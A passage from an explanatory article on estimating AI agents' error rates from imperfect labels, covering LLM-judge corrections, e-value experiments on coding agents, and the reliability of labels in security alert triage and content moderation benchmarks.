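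| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.13 |

The first two ways of using the judge are much worse than ignoring it. Even PPI++ helps only a little. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of human labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the judge explains. For the refund judge, R² is 0.14, so about 860 labels with the judge are as good as 1,000 without it. If its false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would save 58% of the labels. With the rate still at 1%, it would save 80% if the agent were wrong in 10% of cases.

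*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a related result that these corrections can at best halve the number of human labels if the judge is only as accurate as the model it grades. The refund judge is right on about 99.0% of decisions and the agent on about 99.8%, so the shop shouldn't expect the judge to reduce human labelling by much.

Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking of the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They used people's votes on about 45 comparisons per pair of models and a judge's verdicts on the rest. The 90% confidence interval for a win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, but 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is nearly useless. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative that estimates the agent's failure rate and the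 judge's two error rates together by constrained maximum likelihood.

### When the corrections fail

The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that it still works when the share of errors in the human-labelled cases differs from the share in live traffic, as long as the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose the shop reuses an old test set in which 10% of decisions are wrong, and the judge marks 9.9% as wrong. Prediction-powered inference would add the missing 0.1 points to the judge's live figure, raising it from 1.18% to 1.28%. The true live rate is 0.2%, which the Rogan–Gladen correction would return.

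A judge's error rates can differ between the agents it grades, so rates measured once may not apply to a new agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at grading its answers. The judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

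With shared error rates, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, by about 15 points, but its interval still excluded the true lead. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by s − f, so when that difference is small, a slight mistake in the error rates causes a large mistake in the result.

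Checking the judge beforehand doesn't always prevent this. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the judge's quality did not clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

A new version of the refund agent could cause the same problem by writing differently. Suppose it makes as many errors as the old version, but its longer explanations raise the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.3%. Using the judge's old error rates, the shop would calculate an error rate of 0.54% for the new version and might wrongly reject it. The shop should collect fresh human labels for each version it wants to compare.

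PPI++ usually estimates λ from the same human labels, which causes problems when there are few of them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ can then do worse than human labels alone, unless the judge's verdicts correlate well enough with the true labels. For normally distributed data and n labels, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), or 0.1 with 102 labels. Errors can also be so rare that a month's 1,000 random labels contain none, in which case the estimated λ is zero and PPI++ reports an error rate of exactly 0%. The shop can reduce this risk by fixing λ in advance from earlier months.

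### Letting the judge choose what people label

The refund shop would gain more by using the judge to decide which decisions its experts should read. The judge marks about 1,178 decisions, of which 180 are wrong. The remaining 98,822 contain 20 errors. If the shop treats the two groups as strata and divides its 1,000 labels by Neyman's rule, about 230 go to the marked decisions and 770 to the rest. The standard error falls to 0.06 points, less than half that of PPI++, and the experts find about 35 errors instead of 2.

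The shop does not need to know the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate for this, because the experts' labels alone determine the estimate. As with the shop's risk rules, the experts will usually find no agent errors in the low-risk cases they label, which makes the estimate slightly too low in most months. A judge can replace more of the human labels when errors are common, or when its false positive rate is well below the agent's error rate.

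### When nobody can supply a label

All of these methods need some true labels. Cho and colleagues consider decisions that have none, such as changes to a user interface. Suppose the shop also has a coding agent that redesigns its wish-list page to get more customers to use it.

The shop could check whether engineers later reverse a change, which would probably mean they thought it was a mistake. But a change that slightly reduces use may stay in place for years because nobody notices, and engineers may reverse a good change that happened to coincide with an outage. The shop could also look at complaints, but customers may object to a moved button even if they use the page more. Reversals and complaints can reveal serious failures, but not how common they are.

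An experiment gives better evidence. The shop shows the new page to half its visitors, chosen at random, and the old page to the rest. With 10,000 visitors in each group and about 10% of them using the page, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a real improvement of 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the shop marked a change correct whenever a test at the 5% level favoured it, an agent that made 100 useless changes would earn about five "correct" labels. It would earn more if the shop checked the results every day and stopped each test when the result looked favourable.

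### E-values

Cho and colleagues measure the evidence from each experiment with e-values instead of turning it into a yes-or-no label. An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It resembles the amount returned by a €1 bet against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching €20 is good evidence that the hypothesis is false.

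With convenient numbers, their example for a yes-or-no outcome works as follows. The shop compares pairs of visitors, one on the new page and one on the old. It bets €1 against the hypothesis that the new page is no better, and multiplies its money after each pair:

- by 1.44 if only the visitor on the new page uses the wish list
- by 0.64 if only the visitor on the old page uses it
- by 0.96 if both or neither do

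If half of the visitors use the list on each page, the four outcomes are equally likely, and the average multiplier is (1.44 + 0.64 + 0.96 + 0.96)/4 = 1. If the share is the same on both pages but isn't half, or is lower on the new page, the average is below 1.

Suppose that after 100 pairs, only the new-page visitor used the list in 30, only the old-page visitor did in 15, and the other 55 were ties. The €1 has become about €7.40, which is some, but not strong, evidence that the change helped. Unlike with an ordinary significance test, the shop can continue or stop at any time without invalidating the result. A second e-value, with the first two multipliers swapped, measures the evidence that the change did harm.

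### From e-values to bounds on an error rate

To estimate what share of the agent's changes were correct, the shop adds up the evidence. In a simple version of the method, it gives each change a count of

max(1 − (e − 1)/9, 0)

where e is the final e-value against the change being correct. (The shop could choose a number other than 9, as long as it did so in advance.) A change with no evidence either way has e = 1 and counts as one correct change. If e is 10 or more, the change counts as zero. If e is close to zero, it counts as 1.11.

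Suppose the agent made ten changes. Four have an e-value of at least 10, four have an e-value of 1, and two have an e-value close to zero. Their counts add up to about 6.2, so the estimated upper bound on the share of correct changes is 62%. The bound is valid on average because a correct change's e-value averages at most 1, which makes its count average at least 1, and a wrong change's count is never negative. The same calculation with the other e-value gives an upper bound on the share of wrong changes, and subtracting that bound from 100% gives a lower bound on the share of correct ones.

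Cho and colleagues' full method uses both e-values in each bound and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. For a 90% confidence set, it tests every possible combination of correct and wrong labels by calculating how much a shared pot of money would have grown from bets against that combination. It rejects the combinations for which the pot grew at least tenfold, and those that remain give the range of possible shares.

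The method also allows for agents that react to their own results. In one example, a false alarm about a good change leads the agent to make a bad change. The 90% confidence set would miss the truth 14.5% of the time if an analyst chose the bets separately for each combination of labels, but only 4.5% of the time if the analyst used the same bets for all combinations.

### Comparing two coding agents without an answer key

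In their case study, Cho and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to speed up NetworkX, an open-source Python package for analysing networks. Each model could propose up to 50 changes. A change counted as correct if it reduced the average running time by at least a chosen percentage compared with the previous version. The researchers timed both versions on randomly generated networks that the agents had no access to. They stopped timing once either e-value reached 100 or they had completed 150 pairs of runs.

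For a minimum speed-up of 5%, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct changes was about 15% for Opus, and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 11%. The 90% confidence sets showed that both models made some changes that saved at least 10%.

This suggests that Opus was better, but each model was run only once, on one package. The 15% and 11% are also bounds that hold on average, so either could be wrong for a single run. The shares probably also depend on the number of proposals, because each successful change leaves less time to save.

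Timing a program again takes little effort, but the refund shop would need thousands of real visitors to test each change to its wish list. It would also have to choose the outcome carefully, because an annoying pop-up might increase use of the list and drive customers away. Cho and colleagues' definition of a correct change can include a second measure that must not get worse, such as the number of crashes. The shop could use the number of customers it loses as its second measure.

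Experiments can't label the refund agent's ordinary decisions. The shop could pay goodwill refunds to a random half of the customers who miss the deadline and see whether they buy more afterwards. The result might be a good reason to change the returns policy, but it wouldn't show whether a particular customer was owed €80 under the existing one.

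## Security alerts: what analysts' verdicts are worth as labels

Security analysts were judging automated alerts long before AI agents needed grading. Software monitors a company's network and computers and raises an alert when something matches a rule, such as many failed logins within a minute. An analyst reads the alert and either closes it as harmless or escalates it for a fuller investigation. This work is called alert triage, and the team that does it is a security operations centre (SOC). AI agents now do some of this triage, and they can err by closing an alert about a real attack or by escalating a harmless one. Analysts' past verdicts seem to offer ready-made labels for identifying both mistakes.

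### 115 million alerts and 11 attacks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the security operations centre of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Its network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day for a team of nine. Forensic investigations confirmed 11 successful attacks in that period. About 0.01% of the alerts, roughly 12,000, were related to a successful attack.

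Those 12,000 alerts came from very few attacks. In November 2021, an intruder got in through a misconfigured database and used the server to attack other machines. The timeline of this break-in contains about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. An agent that escalated one of these alerts and closed the rest would have a sensitivity of 0.1% if the SOC counted alerts, but 100% if it counted attacks. If the agent instead escalated all 1,100 but closed the only three alerts from a quieter attack, it would catch 99.7% of the alerts and half of the attacks. A SOC that wants to know whether its agent would notice an intruder should count attacks.

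Even a perfect triage score would leave out four of the 11 attacks, because they could not be detected from the network alerts.

The best evidence also comes late. Yang and colleagues studied 227 successful attacks over 20 years and found that the SOC detected 66% of them on the day they happened, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. A verdict that an analyst records within minutes is therefore provisional, and a SOC that uses it as a label should be ready to change it months later.

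### What counts as a false positive

In security, "true positive" and "false positive" usually describe the alert, not the agent's decision about it. Yang and colleagues use four categories:

- A true attack compromised a system or caused damage.
- An attack attempt was hostile but failed.
- A benign trigger is an alert whose rule matched correctly, but for a reason the organisation accepts. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the SOC tolerates because an old system needs it.
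- A false positive is harmless activity that the software mistook for an attack.

Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attempts made up at least 27%. Many people would call both "false positives" because neither led to damage.

The choice can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose an agent triages 10,000 alerts in these proportions, with the remaining 24% being false positives in the narrow sense. It escalates the single alert from a true attack, 300 of the 2,700 failed attempts, 60 of the 4,900 benign triggers and 40 of the 2,399 false positives.

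| Alerts that should be escalated | Caught by the agent | Share caught | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1 of 1 | 100% | 4.0% |
| True attacks and failed attempts | 301 of 2,701 | 11% | 25.0% |
| Every alert whose rule matched correctly | 361 of 7,601 | 5% | 72.8% |

Hardly any SOC would want the last policy, but a dataset's makers can impose it by accident if they use only two labels and file benign triggers under "true positive". A SOC could reasonably choose either of the first two. Since 2020, the SOC in Illinois has automatically blocked the addresses behind some alerts, and that may be the only response a failed attempt needs. It would therefore help to label the response each alert called for (close, block or escalate) as well as its cause.

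Finer categories can also hide a questionable labelling rule. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides alerts that need no action into four groups: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data and insufficient evidence. Its triage system had an F1 score of 0.86 for recognising that an alert needed no action, but averaged 0.69 for choosing the right group. The groups help engineers because a flawed detection rule and faulty data need different repairs. But an alert with insufficient evidence could still be an attack, and an agent graded this way gets credit for closing it.

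### A million verdicts from Microsoft's customers

The largest public collection of analysts' verdicts is GUIDE. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) introduces the dataset and describes Microsoft's triage model. GUIDE contains about a million incidents, each a group of related alerts, from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. The organisations' own analysts graded every incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive", which is roughly a benign trigger.

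These labels have a major advantage over a vendor's own because the analysts know which server runs the weekly security scan and which employee is travelling, and they gain little from making Microsoft's model look good. However, they presumably graded incidents to clear their queues, not to build a reference standard.

Analysts also graded only some of the incidents. The region that GUIDE comes from produced about 4.7 million incidents in two weeks, so the million in the dataset would be about a fifth of the total if both periods were similar. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts do not grade every type of incident, which creates verification bias if the ungraded incidents differ from the graded ones.

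The meaning of "benign positive" also varies between SOCs and within them. In a test on 9,160 incidents, Microsoft's model disagreed with the customer's grade on 614, or 6.7%, and 81% of these disagreements involved the benign positive category. Merging benign positives with false positives lowers the disagreement rate to 3.8%, while merging them with true positives lowers it to 4.2%.

Freitas and Gharib describe the most serious mistake, giving a true positive one of the two harmless grades, as rare, at 2.4%. That is the share of all incidents in the test. Customers had graded only 1,149 incidents as true positives, and the model got 220 of those wrong, or 19%. Its sensitivity was therefore 81%, which sounds much less reassuring. (In the live product, the model shows a recommendation only when it is confident enough, which is the case for 41% of incidents.)

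### Closing an alert without reading it

An analyst who marks an incident "false positive" may have traced it to a harmless cause. They may also have closed it because the same rule had often been wrong before, or because their shift was ending. The dataset records the same label in each case. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier research that found large organisations can receive 232 incidents a day and never resolve about half of them, so unread incidents are probably common.

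An agent graded against analysts' verdicts can score better by closing real attacks that the analysts closed without examining. Suppose analysts close 10,000 alerts in a month, examine only 2,000 of them, and label the rest "false positive". If one in every thousand of those 8,000 is a real attack, eight attacks will be mislabeled. The grading will then count eight errors against an agent that escalates them all and none against an agent that closes them.

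A SOC could remove the worst of these labels without hiring anyone. Microsoft's software records when an analyst opens the details of an alert, and Freitas and colleagues use these records to study which incidents attract attention. A SOC could use the same records to find closed incidents that nobody had opened. A verdict on an unopened alert is a guess, and the SOC should treat that alert as unlabelled, though opening an alert doesn't prove that someone read it carefully.

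Newer verdicts may also be influenced by the model that is trained on them. Since April 2024, Microsoft has shown its model's recommendations to customers' analysts, and it retrains the model every week on past grades. If analysts accept some recommendations without checking them, the model is partly learning from its own answers, much as Datadog's agent could when it drafted its own labels.

### Labels made for grading

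In July 2026, Freitas and colleagues published a different kind of label for part of GUIDE. Security experts went through the full queues of 499 organisations and ranked the 20 incidents in each queue that analysts should investigate first, producing 9,980 labelled incidents. The experts followed a written rubric covering urgency, business impact and signs of an active break-in. They did not see the output of any ranking system, and a further step settled their disagreements.

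This avoids several of the problems with everyday verdicts. Someone looked at every incident in the queue specifically to label it, including incidents that no software had flagged as important. But the labels rank incidents by priority, and a real attack can rank low if the damage is small or already contained, so an incident outside the top 20 isn't necessarily harmless. The labels can show whether an agent works on the right incidents first, but not how often it wrongly closes an attack.

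Hiding the rankings also doesn't ensure that the experts judge independently of the people who built the ranking system. Experts reviewed live queues from 1,000 other organisations in the same way, and Microsoft's system agreed with 92.8% of their top ten on average. Without a set of weights chosen by security researchers, the figure was 79.3%. Those weights may well capture what matters, but some of the 13.5-point gain could reflect a shared opinion if the reviewers came from the same research community as the people who chose the weights. Reviewers from the customers' own SOCs could test this by reviewing a few dozen queues.

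### Replaying a recorded attack

Researchers don't need anyone's verdict if they stage the attack themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through ordinary monitoring software. An alert counts as attack-related if it matches an event that the recording's makers marked as part of the attack, and as benign otherwise. The agent starts with one alert, searches the surrounding records and decides whether to close or escalate it.

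Five common designs for such an agent all did badly on the 1,247 alerts, and even the best of them wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack-related ones. A new design called AIDA, in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, wrongly closed only 3.1% and had an F1 score of 0.958.

The mix of cases makes this score hard to interpret. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about web server errors, and neither rule produced any benign alerts in the sample. A program that investigated nothing, but escalated every alert from these two rules and closed all others, would miss 5 attack-related alerts and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score would be 0.99, higher than AIDA's.

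AIDA did not have this shortcut built in, and it also scored 0.927 on a second recording with a different attack. But on a real network, broken links and faulty programs cause web server errors every day. A benchmark that contained such errors would better test whether an agent can tell them from an attack.

Attacks are also far more common in ALERT-BENCH, at 18% of alerts, than in real life. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts. At that rate, if 10 of 100,000 alerts came from attacks, as in Illinois, AIDA would escalate about 1,170 benign alerts along with the 10 real ones.

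A label can be true by construction even when no one could work it out from the evidence. Three of the attack-related alerts had log entries identical to those of harmless activity, apart from details such as the time. AIDA closed all three, and they account for nearly half of its seven misses. As with the son's refund, the label is factually correct, but it isn't clear that the agent did anything unreasonable.

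### Where SIR-Bench's human figures come from

Amazon Web Services built *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) to test its own agent for investigating security incidents in cloud systems. The researchers took 129 patterns from past incidents, recreated them in test accounts and carried out the attacks. They also used a language model to write variations, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these as unrealistic. For harmless cases, the researchers staged legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as an administrator's routine changes. The benchmark has 794 cases, 475 of them attacks. One engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it.

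The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues say human analysts typically detect 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. On these figures, the agent is better than people at finding attacks and about as good at dismissing false alarms.

No analyst worked on the 794 cases for this comparison. The human figures come from what the paper calls "SOC operational data", and it gives no sample size or source for them. Those figures reflect people handling real incidents under time pressure, while the agent handled staged ones. Operational records also leave out attacks that nobody discovered, so the true human detection rate could be lower than 85%. But the analysts might have done much better on the staged cases. Giving a hundred of these cases to analysts with the same tools would show how they compare with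 the agent, at a modest cost.

The overall rejection rate of 73.4% doesn't match the rates Begimher and colleagues report for each type of incident, which range from 47.8% for malicious files to 82.7% for misconfigured systems. Weighting these rates by the number of cases gives about 69%, which would put the agent just below the human range instead of inside it. Because the rates vary so much, the overall figure also depends on how many cases of each type the designers included. A SOC with mostly malicious-file alerts should expect about half of its false alarms to get through.

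### Old labels in a new benchmark

Researchers have tested intrusion detectors on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset for years. A Canadian institute created it by running attacks on a test network over five days in 2017, and labelled more than 2.8 million network connections. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) went back to the raw recordings and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records.

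The dataset's makers had labelled a connection as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a certain period, without checking what it contained. Many connections labelled as attacks on websites or as traffic from infected machines carried no data from the attacker, so no attack could have taken place in them. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these as "Attempted". Another fault in the software split the ends off many connections and counted them as separate connections. These fragments made up about a quarter of the dataset and were given the label of the connection they came from.

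*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports errors in the other direction, in which attacks were carried out but not correctly labelled. An agent that recognised such an attack would lose points.

High scores did not reveal these faults. Engelen and colleagues note that researchers had treated their detectors' success in tests as the only confirmation that the dataset was correct. A detector trained on faulty labels can learn to reproduce the faults, and will then score well on a test set that shares them.

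Corrected versions have since been released, and the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists several. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses one of them and also removes duplicates and connections with conflicting labels. But tests of AI agents have also used the old labels. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues took 35 of their benchmark's 135 triage cases from CIC-IDS2017, and 30 of those 35 are supposed to be false alarms. They separated harmless traffic from attacks using the dataset's published attack times, which Engelen and colleagues had found to be imprecise.

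The dataset's faults may not affect any of the 35 labels, and most of the benchmark's cases come from another source. But 35 cases are few enough for an expert to check by hand, and anyone who builds a small benchmark from a large old dataset should have the labels checked this way.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

All of these labels record whether an alert was harmless, but few record why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six real cases from their own workplace. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes in total to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

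The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right (83%). They explained 57 of those 60, but the researchers judged only 22 of those explanations correct (39%). In one case, a firewall rule allowed unusual traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one identified the reason. Some said the traffic simply felt normal. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not reliably explain their verdicts better.

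According to the study's main table, four of the six alarms were false, so someone who called every alarm false without looking would have been right 67% of the time. This baseline makes the 83% less impressive. The analysts recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 attempts, a sensitivity of 79%.

The correct answer for one of the alerts is itself uncertain. The table lists an alert about a routine Windows connection check as a false alarm, but according to a footnote, this machine should never have made such a check and the alert was "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who called the alert false were wrong and the other three were right, and the share of correct verdicts falls from 83% to 75%.

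The study is too small to show how often analysts in general can explain their verdicts. By Wilson's method, 22 correct explanations out of 57 is consistent with a true share of 27% to 52%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same 12 people answered about the same six cases. The time limit probably hurt the explanations more than the verdicts. The researchers also graded strictly, rejecting answers such as "this is suspicious", and some analysts may have understood more than they wrote down.

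A SOC that stores only verdicts can't tell whether an analyst dismissed an alert because a firewall rule allowed the traffic or because the traffic felt normal. The difference matters if an intruder later takes over a developer's computer, because the traffic may still feel normal, and only someone who knows what the rule allows will notice that the traffic goes beyond it.

Agents can also be right for poor reasons. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, the five common designs often closed an alert after their searches returned no records. This was the right verdict 937 times and the wrong one 211 times, so if only the verdict were graded, 82% of these closures would count as correct. On a real network, where attacks are much rarer, almost all of them would count as correct, even though the same habit could cause an agent to miss an attack.

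SIR-Bench tries to measure the reasons behind a verdict by checking whether the agent finds facts that were not in the original alert. Begimher and colleagues report that their agent found 41.9% of the facts the engineers had listed for the attacks. This can't be the average across the four incident types, because it equals the figure for the best type and the other three range from 18.0% to 35.7%. Weighting the types by their number of attacks gives about 34%. The idea is still good, and a SOC could apply it to human labels by asking for one checkable fact with each verdict, such as "the address belongs to our security scanner", and having a second person verify a sample of these facts.

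### What other agents can borrow

The refund shop also has benign triggers. Its risk rules might flag a €2,400 refund that turns out to be for a school returning 30 pairs of headphones. The rule matched correctly and the agent was right to pay. If the shop records only "false alarm", it can't tell whether to fix the rule, so it should label the flag and the agent's decision separately.

The shop can also borrow the idea of discarding unexamined verdicts. Suppose its staff review the agent's refunds in a queue and approve 400 of them in an hour. The system can log which order records they open, and an approval should not count as a label if the reviewer never opened the order record.

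Anyone building a test set can first try the simplest possible rule on it, as with ALERT-BENCH's two detection rules. If refusing every refund after day 30 gets 98% of the shop's test cases right, the set contains too few holiday extensions and faulty products to test whether the agent can handle them.

Staged cases are less useful outside security. A security team that stages an attack knows for certain that it was an attack. The shop can stage a fraud in the same way, for instance by claiming that a delivered parcel never arrived. But most of its agent's mistakes are probably misreadings of a policy, and to stage one of those, somebody must first decide what the policy requires, which is the same judgment a labeller would have to make.

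Security teams also get late corrections that a shop may never receive. A successful attack often causes damage that somebody notices and investigates for weeks, and the resulting report can overturn the original verdict. An undeserved €80 refund usually prompts no such investigation. The shop therefore needs its random sample more than a security team does, even though a security team's mistakes are far more dangerous.

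Finally, the shop shouldn't copy the way security benchmarks combine the two kinds of mistake into one score. SIR-Bench gives detecting attacks nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms, because a missed attack can be a disaster and a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. With this weighting, an agent that caught every attack and escalated half of all harmless alerts would score 0.91, above the 0.86 that Begimher and colleagues calculate for human analysts. A refund agent that made the same trade-off would stop every undeserved refund but refuse half of all legitimate requests, and the shop would lose customers.

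## Content moderation: labels under a contested policy

A moderation decision is correct if it follows the platform's own policy, but competent people who have read the policy still disagree about what it forbids. No investigation will establish whether a post was "rude", whereas a security team can often learn months later whether an alert came from an intruder. Longer policies have not ended the disagreements. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 26,000 in Meta's.

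### How often moderators overrule each other

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers and automated tools approve or remove posts and comments. Of 4.3 million such actions, 13.5% belonged to cases in which two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions.

Some of these disputes came from simple mistakes. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Others depended on how someone read the user's intent. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones, while formatting rules rarely caused disputes.

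It is unclear from the paper how many disputes were between people. Cases with only human moderators accounted for 54% of the actions in disputed cases, but only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. The first figure counts actions and the second may count cases, but even then, both can be right only if the average dispute between people had more than 27 actions.

The 13.5% probably understates how often moderators would disagree if two of them read every comment. The logs contain only about 1.15 actions per comment, so only one moderator read most of them. However, these communities volunteered to publish their logs, and many discuss politics or other controversial topics, so their moderators may disagree more often than those elsewhere.

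Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as the ground truth. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had on average 51 more days of experience, which the researchers interpret as experts correcting beginners. It may also just mean that senior moderators make the final decision.

Language models were poor at predicting that final decision. The best of six, Llama 70B, had an average F1 score across approvals and removals of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between people, where a coin toss would score about 0.5. It also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases involving bots, so human disagreement isn't the only thing that makes a decision hard to predict.

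### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues had two people read every post. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts:

- random posts
- moderated posts, which Bluesky had labelled as, for example, pornographic, threatening or rude
- near-moderated posts, which had no such label but closely resembled the moderated ones
- safe posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

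Two of the researchers practised on 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for difficult cases. They then independently labelled every post as safe or unsafe, using Bluesky's published definitions. They disagreed on 31 posts in the random set, settled 21 by discussion and gave the other 10 to a third researcher. After refining the guidelines, they labelled the other sets, and the third researcher settled every remaining disagreement.

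The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report for Google's Gemini 3.5 when it had the full policy.

| Set of 1,000 posts | Annotators disagreed | Final label "unsafe" | Gemini 3.5 differed from final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 2.7% | about 2.4% |
| Near-moderated | 12.0% | 34.6% | about 12.0% |
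| Moderated | 16.3% | 83.7% | about 13.6% |

Gemini did worst on the posts that people found hardest, so a tester could report an accuracy anywhere from 86% to 100% by choosing which posts to include. With 900 safe posts and 100 moderated ones, Gemini would be about 98.6% accurate and the annotators would disagree on only 1.6% of posts. Those figures would look excellent without showing how the model or the annotators handle borderline posts.

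Easy cases raise even the benchmark's own agreement figure. Majumdar and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which matches the value for all 4,000 posts together. In the random set, only 27 posts were finally labeled "unsafe", so the two annotators can have agreed on that label for at most 27 posts, and they disagreed on 31. Kappa for that set can't have been higher than about 0.62, unless the team later changed labels on which both had agreed. Similar reasoning gives a maximum of about 0.57 for the moderated set. Pooling the sets raises kappa because it also counts agreement on easy distinctions, such as between a university's announcement and pornography.

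F1 depends heavily on how common violations are, so it is a poor way to compare sets with different shares of them. Gemini's F1 was 0.92 on the moderated posts and only 0.60 on the random ones, which makes it seem better on the moderated posts, but a program that marked every moderated post as unsafe would score 0.91 on them.

The random set is still the right one for estimating how often a system errs in ordinary traffic, but it contains only 27 unsafe posts. Gemini caught about 18 of them (67%), with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 48% to 81%.

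### Did Bluesky miss these posts?

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Bluesky's own system misses many harmful posts, because they judged 34.6% of the near-moderated ones unsafe. A single researcher decided the 120 posts on which the two annotators disagreed. If the researcher ruled all 120 unsafe, both annotators had agreed that only 22.6% of the near-moderated posts were unsafe, which would still be a substantial gap in Bluesky's coverage.

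The more serious doubt is about the policy. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky leaves these to human moderators and does not publish the detailed rules they follow. The researchers were not professional moderators, and they judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which might show that an insult was a joke between friends. The refund shop's holiday extension could mislead an outside labeller in the same way.

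Reading a model's reasons did not make the researchers agree much more. Two of them chose the better decision for moderated posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had labeled differently, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27. When one model had labeled a post rude and the other safe, the researchers made the same choice 40% of the time.

### Removing what stays ambiguous

A benchmark can avoid such arguments by leaving out the posts that cause them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke the public policies of platforms such as YouTube and TikTok into 93 small rules, then collected pairs of images and texts to test whether models can apply them. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every pair twice, and a human expert reviewed any pair on which the four verdicts differed. The experts reviewed 1,161 pairs and removed 86 that had no stable interpretation, leaving 2,166 in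 the benchmark. (The published outcomes add up to 1,177, perhaps because some came from a separate audit of unanimous cases.)

This procedure checks for disagreement between models, not between people. When both models apply a vague clause the same way, an expert sees the pair only if it is among the 300 unanimous cases in the audit.

Lu and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from missing context. A platform might allow a picture of an injury in a medical lesson but not in a video for children. If an item doesn't reveal its audience or purpose, it is labelled "underdetermined" until somebody supplies the missing fact. Human experts scored 88.9 out of 100 at recognising such items, while the best model scored 64.5.

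Removing 86 of about 2,250 pairs hardly affects a score. A model that was right on 90% of the rest and guessed on those 86 would score 88.5% on the full set. The effect is larger when disputes are common. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the moderated Bluesky posts on which the annotators agreed, and on half of the disputed ones. Its accuracy is 83.5%, but a tester who dropped every disputed post would report 90%, even though a live moderation system has to decide those posts too.

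### Scoring disputed questions separately

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, keep the disputed labels but score them differently. They use PoliTok-DE, a collection of TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. Alpha was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.74 on whether it concerned Saxony, but only 0.48 on whether it was intolerant, and 0.55 and 0.38 on two questions about the kind of entertainment it offered.

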